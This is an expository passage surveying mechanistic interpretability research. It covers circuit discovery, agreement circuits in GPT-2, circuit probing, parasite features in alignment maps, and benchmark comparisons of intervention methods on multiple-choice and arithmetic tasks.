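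The answer also depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Circuits of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were highly consistent within a task. But they were not specific to that task, because ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent.

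### Sorting the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose to sort the examples before looking for circuits. Their version of this works as follows:

1. For each example, estimate the effect of every connection on the answer.
2. Mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Compress these marks into 20 numbers per example.
4. Group examples with similar numbers, using a standard clustering method.
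5. Find a separate circuit for each group.

The method uses no task or variant labels. On a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated lists in GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, none with examples of both tasks. On the seven pairs of variants without any transfer, it put all the indirect-object sentences and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random sorting.

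Examples can rely on different connections because their words or layout differ, even if the model follows the same steps, so finding groups of examples doesn't prove that the groups use different algorithms. Rai and colleagues therefore checked whether each group's circuit explained some examples much better than others. For four of the seven pairs, the circuits clearly divided the variants between them, and for a fifth they did so weakly. Random groups produced such a division for two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random groups.

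The researchers also set the number of groups when they compared variants of one task, because the method otherwise formed too many. On a new dataset, nobody would know the right number. Researchers have less to specify at the start with this method, but more to interpret afterward. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and somebody still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common and which algorithm its circuit carries out.

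### A few sentences or a whole toy task

Some interpretability researchers doubt the value of studying a language model on such a narrow set of sentences. They would rather train a small network on the task and study it on all its inputs. A language model probably stores many overlapping features and circuits, and most of them may stay inactive on sentences about Mary and John, so an explanation can look complete until somebody tests it on other text. Sentences of this form are also rare on the web, so getting better at them in particular would have lowered the model's training loss very little. In a small network trained only on the task, anything the explanation misses shows up as an error on the task.

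The negative name movers illustrate the problem. They appear to work against the right answer on the templates, and Wang and colleagues could only guess that they help the model to hedge. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* links them to copy suppression, a general tendency of some heads to lower the model's confidence in repeating a word. Nobody could have identified this role from the templates alone. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites studies in which circuits for different tasks share components, and others in which methods for finding circuits generalised poorly to adversarial examples.

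Wang and colleagues also tested the heads on inputs outside their templates. On repeated sequences of random tokens, both previous-token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the three duplicate-token heads behaved as their names suggest. The third duplicate-token head did not, and its name describes only part of what it does. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current word, but it attends to an earlier occurrence when the word is a repeated name.

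A toy network avoids these surprises, partly because it has much less to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have already reduced the task to a purely symbolic form in small models. A network trained only on symbolic strings does not have to suppress copying in general, and it may have enough room to keep every feature separate. Its algorithm could be clear and still differ from GPT-2's, much as the small network for modular addition suggested the wrong circle for calendar months in Llama.

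The narrow study is more likely to mislead someone about what a head is for, and the toy study about what a language model does. For questions about the language model, the first mistake is easier to correct because the researcher can try more kinds of sentences on the same model. Wang and colleagues needed only one additional sentence about Mary to find inputs that their algorithm doesn't cover. Experiments on a toy network could not have shown how often GPT-2 small gets those inputs wrong.

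## Agreement between subject and verb

The template about Mary and John covers one narrow kind of sentence, whereas subject-verb agreement is a general rule of English that linguists described long before language models existed. A present-tense verb has the same number as its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". A researcher can label thousands of sentences as having a singular or plural subject, then look for that variable inside a model.

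A verb agrees with its subject's main noun, even when other nouns come between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", would write "is". Researchers call a noun like "cabinet" a distractor. Sentences with distractors are useful because the grammatical rule and the nearest-noun shortcut lead to different verbs.

The rule is less clear in other cases. Americans usually write "the committee has decided", while British writers also use "have". Two singular nouns joined by "and" normally take a plural verb, but most people would say "macaroni and cheese is". With "or", many style guides recommend making the verb agree with the nearer noun, as in "the manager or the assistants are", although agreeing with the nearer noun is a mistake in the sentence about the keys. Before labelling such subjects as singular or plural,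 researchers have to decide whose usage counts as correct.

Lepori and colleagues looked for the subject's number (singular or plural) in GPT-2. In all six agreement examples they give from their dataset, such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires" and "the authors behind the assistants", the subject is also the first noun. A model could therefore choose the right verb by matching it to the first noun, without identifying the subject. A sentence beginning "Near the cabinets, the key" would distinguish the two rules, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular.

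Even with the labels settled, linguistics supplies only this one intermediate variable, not the rest of the algorithm for predicting the next word.

### Searching for a single variable

Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing for this situation. In the experiment on a² − b², they used it to choose between two known algorithms, but the method only needs labels for one variable. It searches a single attention or feed-forward block for weights that compute the variable:

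1. Label the beginnings of many sentences by the subject's number.
2. Freeze the model's weights and attach a mask to the block, with one entry per neuron. A 1 keeps the neuron and a 0 removes it. The entries can take values in between at first, and harden into 0s and 1s during training.
3. Run the sentences and record what the masked block adds to the activations at the last token, where the model predicts the verb.
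4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent until sentences with the same label get similar outputs and sentences with different labels get different ones. A penalty for every neuron kept makes the circuit small.
5. Check on new sentences whether the outputs fall into two groups.
6. Remove the neurons that the mask kept, restore the others, and test whether the model still prefers the correct verb.

Step 4 uses the soft nearest neighbours loss. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for one sentence is

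−log(closeness to sentences with the same label ÷ closeness to all other sentences),

where the closeness of two outputs is e to the power of minus their distance, and the closeness to several sentences is the sum. For example, take two sentences with plural subjects and two with singular ones. If all four outputs are equally far apart, a third of the closeness comes from the sentence with the same label, and the loss is 1.10. The distance is 0 for outputs that point in the same direction and 2 for outputs that point in opposite directions. If the plural outputs all point one way and the singular outputs the opposite way, the loss falls to 0.24.

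The test in step 5 is fairly strict. It picks one output at random for each of the two labels, then gives every new sentence the label of the output closer to its own. An ordinary probe can use any trace of the variable, but this test works only if the variable dominates the circuit's output.

With circuit probing, a researcher can remove the variable but can't set it to another value, because nobody knows how several circuits in a block combine into its output. The researcher therefore can't replace "plural" with "singular" and check for the predicted verb, as in an interchange intervention. Lepori and colleagues also warn that circuit probing can provide evidence that a model computes something, but not that it doesn't.

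### What GPT-2 does with number

Lepori and colleagues tested agreement by comparing the scores of "is" and "are". They also studied reflexive pronouns, which have to match the noun they refer to, as in "the consultants injured themselves". They compared "themselves" with "himself" and, separately, with "herself". In some of these sentences, such as "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the pronoun has to match the second noun, so a model that always matched it to the first would fail.

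They searched for circuits using sentences with one distractor, then tested the ablation on sentences with one and with two, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives". They also looked for weights that register the number of a noun in the first place. The table gives the block where ablation did the most damage, with layers counted from 0:

| Variable | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) |
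|---|---|---|
| Number of an individual noun | Feed-forward block, layer 0 | Feed-forward block, layer 1 |
| Number of the subject, at the verb | Attention block, layer 6 | No clear circuit |
| Number of the noun a reflexive refers to | Attention block, layer 6 | Attention block, layer 7 |

For every circuit in the table, removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little or no effect. This control rules out the possibility that just any damage to the block would have impaired the model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits also mattered on sentences with two distractors, a type of sentence that Lepori and colleagues had not used to find them.

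The experiment on individual nouns tests a stronger prediction. The researchers found those circuits using only nouns that were not the subject, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents". If the circuits register the grammatical number of nouns in general, removing them should also erase the model's information about the subject's number. Removing them reduced agreement nearly to chance in both models. GPT-2 Small probably registers the number of every noun in an early feed-forward block, then uses attention in layer 6 to bring the subject's number to the place where it predicts the verb.

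In two examples, ablating the circuit in layer 6 changes the verbs among the model's fifteen most likely next words. After "The book from the executives", the list normally includes "was" and "is", but with the circuit ablated it includes "were" and "are". After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the ablation adds "is" to the list and removes "are". In both cases, the new verb forms agree with the distractor. Without the circuit, the model may default to agreement with the nearest noun, though two sentences can't establish a pattern.

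In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement and reflexive pronouns hardly overlap. A linguist would describe both tasks with the same variable, whether an earlier noun is singular or plural, but the model seems to compute it separately for each task. Lepori and colleagues found this surprising.

In GPT-2 Medium, ablation caused only small drops in performance on agreement, at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. The researchers suggest that several circuits in different layers may do the same job, so removing one has little effect. A search that tests one block at a time would miss this redundancy. This difference from GPT-2 Small is a good reason not to assume that larger models work the same way.

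### Finding features first and naming them later

Circuit probing starts with a variable that someone has already named. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues found features first and interpreted them afterward. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. They estimated which features affect the model's choice of verb and connected these into a graph. People then interpreted the features by looking at the inputs that activate them.

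A researcher can find a feature for plural subjects this way without having thought of it beforehand. Marks and colleagues also produced graphs for thousands of next-word predictions that have no clear right or wrong answer, and for which nobody could have written the algorithm in advance.

Human hypotheses still affect the method at other points. In the agreement task, a person decides to compare singular verbs with plural ones, so the search finds only features that affect the model's choice between them. A person also has to name the features, and a name may describe only some of the inputs that activate its feature. Marks and colleagues relied on such judgements to edit a classifier, removing the features that people considered irrelevant to its task. This worked significantly better than removing neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage in the comparison. The result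 is good evidence that people had understood the features roughly correctly, since misunderstandings would have led them to remove the wrong ones.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that agreement circuits of this kind had fewer than 250 nodes in two language models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. It also cites newer work in which circuits built from ordinary feed-forward activations were just as small, so a small circuit may not require learned features. The circuit a researcher finds also depends on how they estimate the features' effects. *RelP* (2025) introduces an alternative to a standard gradient method and reports more faithful agreement circuits. The improvement appeared in circuits of neurons, and in circuits of features that left out the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

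Even within one model, the components that handle agreement can change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks this in Pythia models. A different attention head became the main carrier of the subject's number, and fewer neurons took part in agreement, sending their information through the new head. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a sparse circuit captured most of the agreement behaviour.

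### When every algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search can make the swaps that circuit probing can't. But the researcher has to choose which kinds of alignment map to allow, and a flexible map can produce the right result by itself.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a researcher can align any algorithm perfectly with any network if the map between them is unrestricted. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself even if the network doesn't, and choose new activations that lead to the predicted output.

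The experiments confirmed this on hierarchical equality and on sentences about indirect objects. Interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect even in networks with random weights, which had not learned either task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem when linear maps scored above chance in very wide random networks.

The proof describes something like memorization, but the maps in the experiments also worked on inputs they were not trained on, and the paper leaves open why. It recommends linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

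### A gender that controls verbs

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately absurd algorithm to show that linear maps can mislead too. The algorithm uses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if the subject is feminine, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English does this, so a good test should not find the algorithm in one.

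Their thought experiment starts with a model that handles agreement correctly. One direction in some layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron to that layer. It records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour.

A version with two numbers shows how a swap can connect the two. Let the first number be the gender neuron, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let the second steer the verb, which is plural when this number is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are (−1, −1) for the man and (1, −1) for the woman. A linear alignment map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

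new h = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] × w.

If r is (1, 0), the map reads only the gender. If w is (1, 1), it changes both numbers by the same amount. With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the genders differ by 2, and the new activations are (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The steering number is now above zero, so the model writes "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. The four possible swaps give:

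| Base | Source | Activations after the swap | Model's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| Man | Woman | (1, 1) | are | are |
| Woman | Man | (−1, −3) | is | is |
| Woman | Woman | (1, −1) | is | are |

Both swaps between different genders succeed, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the model doesn't connect the two. They prove that a linear map can create this link whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart along the discriminative direction, relative to the variation within each group.

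The last row of the table is the weak point of the example, because the swap changes nothing and the model continues with correct English, contrary to the algorithm. An ordinary accuracy check would therefore reject the algorithm before anyone made a swap. The proof has the same limitation. For two inputs of the same gender, it shows only that the swap leaves the output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the model already followed the algorithm.

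Rotations are more restricted than other linear maps because they have to read and write along the same direction. In the example, a rotation that uses the direction halfway between the two moves the man's activations to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". If the gender neuron took the values −2 and 2, the same rotation would reach (0, 1) and succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

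### From the thought experiment to real models

A real language model already has directions that separate sentences by the subject's gender, so nobody needs to add a neuron to it. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps for the absurd algorithm on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. They compared plain rotations with rotations followed by a further linear step on two dimensions. Because many verbs can follow a subject, they measured how much a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verb forms.

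In Pythia-1b, the paper's main model, the maps with the extra step had strong effects in many layers and did better than plain rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, at the best layer for each kind of map, rotations shifted the odds by a factor of about 8 and the more flexible maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 13 and 12. The paper gives these figures as logarithms. So plain rotations, the usual choice in distributed alignment search, were enough to make gender appear to control the verb. For comparison, a map for the subject's grammatical number in Pythia-1b shifted the odds by a factor of about 74.

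Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that no researcher would propose the gender algorithm, so it is harmless. Their other main case is more worrying because researchers had taken its hypothesis seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 and carry a 1 into the tens. The MIB benchmark includes this carry as a variable that a language model might plausibly compute. If Llama-3.1-8B computes it, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

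Earlier attempts to align the carry using rotations had failed. With the extra linear step, the swaps worked well on 1,000 sums left out of training. Sutter and colleagues then replaced the correct rule, in which the carry changes the answer by 10, with nine false rules that used the numbers from 1 to 9 instead. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each false rule. The success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that Llama carries, because the same method would also have supported nine false rules.

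They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Removing a variable that the model needed should have lowered accuracy more. But models can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers, so the small drop doesn't prove that Llama didn't need the variable. Sutter and colleagues also point out that Llama might still represent a carry in some other, non-linear way.

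### Objections and safeguards

The dispute over such cases predates the term "parasite features". Sutter and colleagues recount that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which a swap combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive but can change the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this alone doesn't make an explanation wrong. The direction in which a model really stores a variable may also have a part that later layers ignore, so a correct swap can change that part too. Atticus Geiger is an author of both Makelov's paper and the reply, which suggests that the disagreement is more about interpretation than facts.

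Sutter and colleagues accept the point about ignored directions but argue that parasite features are different. A parasite feature's discriminative direction may represent something real that the model uses for other purposes, and its steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. They think the explanation is wrong because it joins two causally unrelated directions. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define inside a network. Gender and verb number are obviously unrelated in English, but the judgment is much less obvious for a proposed step of addition.

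Testing on new inputs catches maps that have only memorized their training data, but it did not catch these maps. Sutter and colleagues also made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment, with entertainment standing for positive and food for negative. A swap from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" should then make Llama more likely to call the concert sentence negative. The test sentences used different nouns and adjectives from the training sentences, yet the swaps made the intended label 37 times as likely relative to the other one.

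New inputs are more informative when they lack the cues the map might depend on. Sentences about keys and cabinets, for example, carry little information about gender, so they can test whether a map has linked verbs to the subject's gender. But a researcher has to suspect gender before designing that test.

The false rules for addition suggest a more general control. A researcher can keep the same inputs and kind of map, change the outputs that the algorithm predicts, and train the map again. If nonsense rules score as well as the hypothesis, the score is weak evidence for the hypothesis. This control is similar to testing a probe or an alignment map on a network with random weights, but it uses the model under study.

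The geometry of the activations also helps distinguish the subject's actual number from parasite features. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two dimensions found with a map and recorded how the output changed. For the subject's actual number, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the parasite features, all the original inputs lay in a region where the output did not change, and only the intervention moved them out of it. Another check, based on work by Satchel Grant and colleagues, looks for activations that the model would never produce naturally. This check may miss a parasite feature, because a swap can produce activations that the model does reach naturally, but only from other inputs.

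Other methods may have similar problems. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could combine a discriminative and a steering direction into one feature, which a person might then give a sensible name. Circuit probing seems less prone to this error, because its mask can only remove neurons and can't connect separate directions. But it provides less evidence about what the variable does, since it never changes "singular" to "plural".

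### Does grammar describe the mechanism?

The hypotheses in all the work on agreement came from linguists, which raises the question of whether linguistic theories describe anything inside a network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that mechanistic interpretability could help answer this in much finer detail than probes. So far, the evidence that models follow grammatical rules is much stronger than the evidence about how they do it.

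*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Many compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. On BLiMP, a collection of such pairs in English, the median score was above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for most phenomena that also depend on meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. Of the 140 mechanistic papers in the review, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

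That percentage combines the conclusions of papers that used very different methods, and journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Only 19% of studies used interventions. Probes recovered syntactic information about equally often for all kinds of phenomena, although models handle some much better than others. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with the information. Graichen and colleagues conclude that models know a good deal of syntax but that the mechanisms are poorly understood. They also note that 69% of the articles cover only English, and that models often handle agreement less well with rare or invented words. A model that applied a fully general rule should not have that weakness.

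Linguists and language-model researchers debated the implications of such findings in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to commentaries on their earlier article. They quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of word strings, while human language depends on a system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a model can learn from strings and still represent hierarchical structure, just as people learn from sounds but represent more than sounds.

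Philip Resnik objects that a model and a person may produce the same sentences by different processes, much as sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the processes may differ, but think the comparison would still teach scientists something. By Resnik's argument, a model's correct verbs shouldn't be treated as evidence that it follows the procedure in a grammar book.

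Other researchers doubt that there is anything simple to find. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. That argument doesn't fit agreement well, because people have written down a fairly simple rule for it. The rule doesn't cover every case, but in most sentences it predicts which verb form a good language model will prefer.

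Futrell and Mahowald treat linguistic rules as "Real Patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there may be no single brain state that corresponds to the belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. In the same way, a grammatical rule might describe a model's behaviour correctly without matching any one mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald think researchers are unlikely to find a tidy, classical linguistic algorithm in a language model. They also warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. Mahowald also co-wrote *Parasite Features*.

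Two of the commentators Futrell and Mahowald discuss are more hopeful. R. Thomas McCoy suggests that models may succeed because they have learned the formal structures that linguists propose. Raphaël Millière expects interpretability research to reveal which algorithms the models use. Futrell and Mahowald support both lines of research but doubt that the answers will be so clear-cut.

The results from GPT-2 fit their view reasonably well. Both sizes of the model contain circuits that register whether a noun is singular or plural, but circuit probing found no single circuit for agreement in the larger one, and the smaller one seems to handle verbs and reflexives separately. But on this view a rule can be real without a matching mechanism, so failing to find the mechanism doesn't count against the rule. Testing whether a model runs the algorithm in a grammar book requires a more specific claim.

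The most useful claim to test would be about how the model identifies the subject. Number is easy to label, and there is good evidence that models use it, but the grammatical rule also requires finding the right noun. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* traces a full path from the subject to the prediction in Pythia-1b. Such a path shows which components carry the information from "keys", but not whether the model uses "keys" because it is the head of the subject or because it came first. Sentences in which the head is not the first noun, combined with swaps along that path, could help separate these explanations.

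## Multiple-choice questions

The position of the correct option in a grade-school science question (first, second, third or fourth) is a variable whose exact value is in the answer key, even though nobody can write down how a language model works out the answer. Unlike a plural subject, which many different verbs can follow, a multiple-choice question has a short list of possible answers, so a researcher can predict exactly what the model should answer after a swap.

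### A shared benchmark

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark that includes the carry as a variable, compares interpretability methods on the same models and inputs. Two of its four main tasks, indirect objects and arithmetic, had often been studied before. The researchers chose the other two, which are multiple-choice, because hardly anyone had studied them and methods developed on the same few tasks may not work on others. One asks about something the prompt has just stated ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The other uses school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which require knowledge. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the researchers mostly study a model on tasks where it gets at least 75% right.

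The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the connections that matter for a task, at several circuit sizes starting from 0.1% of all connections. The researchers compute the faithfulness of each circuit, where 1 matches the full model, and summarize it in two ways:

performance ratio = average faithfulness over all sizes

distance from the model = average of |1 − faithfulness| over all sizes.

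A method whose circuits scored 1.2 at every size would have a ratio of 1.2 and a distance of 0.2. A high ratio matters when the goal is to find the parts that help with a task, while a low distance matters more for explaining the whole algorithm, which includes the parts that hurt performance. Methods that estimate effects from gradients did best overall. In some cases they beat exact measurements of each connection's effect, possibly because removing connections one at a time doesn't predict what happens when many are missing.

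*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants improved on the earlier circuits by averaging several methods and discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample. On indirect-object sentences in Llama, one entry had a distance of 0.01, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. No method was best on both measures.

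In the variable track, methods must find the part of the activations that represents a named variable. *MIB* reports that distributed alignment search did best, and it was the only method that learned its features using answers from the written algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. This is disappointing for the approach of finding features first and naming them later, at least when the researcher already knows which variable to look for.

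### How an algorithm supplies the expected answers

The benchmark's algorithm for multiple-choice questions has two steps:

1. Look up the position of the correct option.
2. Output the label at that position.

The first step is just a table of the correct position for every question. It leaves out how a model would find the right option, but the algorithm still gives a definite answer after every swap.

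Muratore and Mathis give an example in which the base prompt says that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. In the source question, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the correct answer is the fourth option, D. If a swap transfers the correct answer's position, the model should answer A, the fourth label in the coconut question. If it transfers the label, the model should answer D. An answer of C would suggest the swap had no effect.

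Some pairs in the benchmark differ only in the correct position, some only in the labels, and some in both. Pairs that differ in both separate the two hypotheses, as in the coconut example. When only the labels differ, transferring the position should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect also passes. This is why even a random subspace scores about 33% for the position. Distributed alignment search reached 91% to 100% at the best layer on the colour questions, so these models seem to store the position separately from the label.

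### Declaring only the answers

Muratore and Mathis wanted to run the same kind of test without a complete algorithm or a prepared list of question pairs. In their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions, the researcher writes down two things:

- a library, which lists one possible answer for each value of the variable
- a transport rule, which says how a swap should change the model's choice among those answers.

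For the coconut question, the library is X, C, P, A, and the rule is that the base takes on the source's position. The researcher doesn't have to say which option is correct.

The model itself provides the expected answer. Let p₁ to p₄ be the probabilities it gives to the four labels. The method computes

Z = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

qᵢ = pᵢ / Z.

The declared mass, Z, is the share of the model's probability that falls on the listed answers. The q values, together called the reading, are the fractions of that share on each answer. If the model gives 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the other three labels, Z is 0.85, and the reading is 0.82 for C and 0.06 for each of the others.

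The swap itself works as in distributed alignment search, within a learned subspace. The usual transport rule sets the target reading, τ, equal to the source's reading:

τ = q(source).

If the model's reading for the source is (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.82), then after the swap the model should also put 82% of the declared mass on the fourth label of the coconut question. The two questions use different letters, but their readings correspond by position.

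Some variables should affect the answer only to certain questions. The benchmark also asks about a city's country, continent and language, and swapping the continent should not change the answer to a question about language. For these questions, the rule is

τ = g × q(source) + (1 − g) × q(base),

where g is 1 if the question asks about the swapped attribute and 0 otherwise.

To learn the subspace, the method pairs questions at random, makes the swap, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to reduce

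loss = −(τ₁ log p₁ + τ₂ log p₂ + τ₃ log p₃ + τ₄ log p₄),

where the p values are the model's probabilities after the swap. The same loss can be written as

loss = entropy(τ) + KL(τ, q after the swap) − log(Z after the swap).

The entropy depends only on the target, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero when the new reading matches the target, and the last term penalizes probability that falls outside the library. Suppose the swapped model gives 0.70 to the fourth label and 0.05 to each of the others. The reading is right, and the last term adds only 0.16. If all four probabilities were ten times smaller, the reading would still be right, but the last term would be 2.47, and the model would probably write something that isn't on the list.

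Muratore and Mathis drop the last term for multiple-choice questions, where including it lowered the score slightly. They keep it for sums, whose answers can take several tokens. In one layer of Gemma, the swapped model ranked the predicted sum above the other listed sum 71% of the time but produced it only 46% of the time, because it often wrote a number that wasn't on the list.

### Comparison with supervised alignment

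The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer. Both trained methods used subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | Distributed alignment search | Declared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | Gemma | 33% | 93% | 92% |
| Position, colour questions | Llama | 33% | 91% | 91% |
| Position, science questions | Gemma | 33% | 88% | 89% |
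| Position, science questions | Llama | 33% | 84% | 92% |
| Carry in addition | Gemma | 26% | 35% | 46% |
| Carry in addition | Llama | 26% | 65% | 64% |
| Continent of a city | Gemma | 62% | 85% | 80% |
| Continent of a city | Llama | 62% | 83% | 77% |

The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on more data and for longer. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount of training on the colour questions in Gemma, distributed alignment search scored 91.7% and the new method scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how it treated the declared mass. So declaring the answers seems to work about as well as writing the algorithm. The new method does worse on facts about cities, probably because the model spreads its probability over many countries, continents and languages. On the continent questions, its top choice from the library was correct only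 43.8% of the time.

Small differences between such scores may be due to chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually report intervention scores without any measure of uncertainty. One simple interval for a score between 0 and 1, based on n independent tests, extends in each direction by

√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted risk of missing the true value. The benchmark scored the position in Gemma on 122 pairs, which at a 5% risk gives an interval of about 12 percentage points either way. This formula is cautious, and comparing the methods pair by pair would give a narrower interval, but a lead of one or two points on so few pairs means little. Asiaee also stresses that a score describes only the population of swaps it was sampled from. A benchmark with more pairs that differ only in their labels, for example, would give even a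 useless subspace a higher score for the position.

Muratore and Mathis also tested what the prepared question pairs contribute. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by 0.07 points when the targets were the model's own readings, and by 1.3 points when the targets were the correct answers. Using only the base questions as sources lowered it by 5.6 points. The prepared pairs therefore help mainly by providing a variety of sources, which a researcher can also get by pairing a larger set of questions at random.

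A test with new labels gives better evidence about what the subspace holds. Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace on questions labeled with capital letters. The swaps worked on every test pair when both questions had lowercase labels. They worked over 92% of the time when only the source had digit labels, but less than half the time when the base did. The model got 95% of questions with digit labels right, so it must be using something besides this subspace to answer them. The position held in the subspace is therefore fairly independent of the source's labels, but the algorithm that turns it into an answer may vary with the base's labels.

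### Science questions without an answer key

The answer to each colour question is in the prompt, so these questions are easy to specify in full. The science questions test the idea better because nobody can write a short program that answers them. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces in Gemma on 2,241 science questions, 79.7% of which the model answered correctly, and tested the subspaces on 589 pairs of new questions.

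They compared four training targets. The first was the model's full reading. The second kept the model's top choice and its probability but spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. The third gave a probability of 1 to the model's top choice, and the fourth gave a probability of 1 to the correct answer. Only the fourth requires an answer key. The table shows how often, after a swap, the model gave its original answer to the source question, whether that answer was right or wrong.

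| Training target | All pairs | Source answered wrongly | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's full reading | 94.8% | 85.9% | 70.0% |
| Top choice with its probability | 95.2% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Top choice only | 92.9% | 79.3% | 68.3% |
| Correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% | not reported |

The choice of answer key matters most on the 111 pairs whose source question the model got wrong. If the model picks the second option when the third is correct, its activations should encode "second", and swapping them should transfer that mistake. Training on the correct answer instead rewards a subspace for producing "third", which is a property of the question rather than of the model's state. This training scores slightly higher on the benchmark's own metric, as expected, because that metric counts correct answers and excludes questions the model gets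 wrong.

The high agreement doesn't show that the subspace carries the position rather than the letter. If two questions both label their options A to D, the fourth option is always D, so transferring the position or the letter gives the same answer. The benchmark's own pairs can distinguish the two, and scores on those pairs are only about 70%.

### Asking for an answer directly

Researchers can also use the library to change the model's answer without a source question. Muratore and Mathis add a controller that compares the reading a researcher requests with the model's current reading and computes a change to the activations within the subspace. The change grows with the difference between the two readings, up to a limit based on the size of ordinary differences between prompts. They train the controller and the subspace together, on readings from real prompts and on random readings.

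On new colour questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. (The agreement on science questions is also 94.8%, but that is a different measure.) For the carry in addition, the rate was 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The controller can also be given a target reading that no prompt in the data produces, such as an even split between two options. For requests for mixed readings, the error is the share of the declared mass that would have to move to match the request. It was 0.10 with the controller, 0.18 with a swap from the most suitable source, and 0.44 with no intervention.

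Steering a variable doesn't require a good account of it, though. The same controller worked 81.7% of the time in a subspace from distributed alignment search, and 83.9% of the time in the directions in which activations vary most, which were not fitted to the position. Much of the new method's lead seems to come from training the subspace and the controller together, which made steering more reliable but lowered interchange accuracy by 1.9 points.

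### What the declaration leaves out

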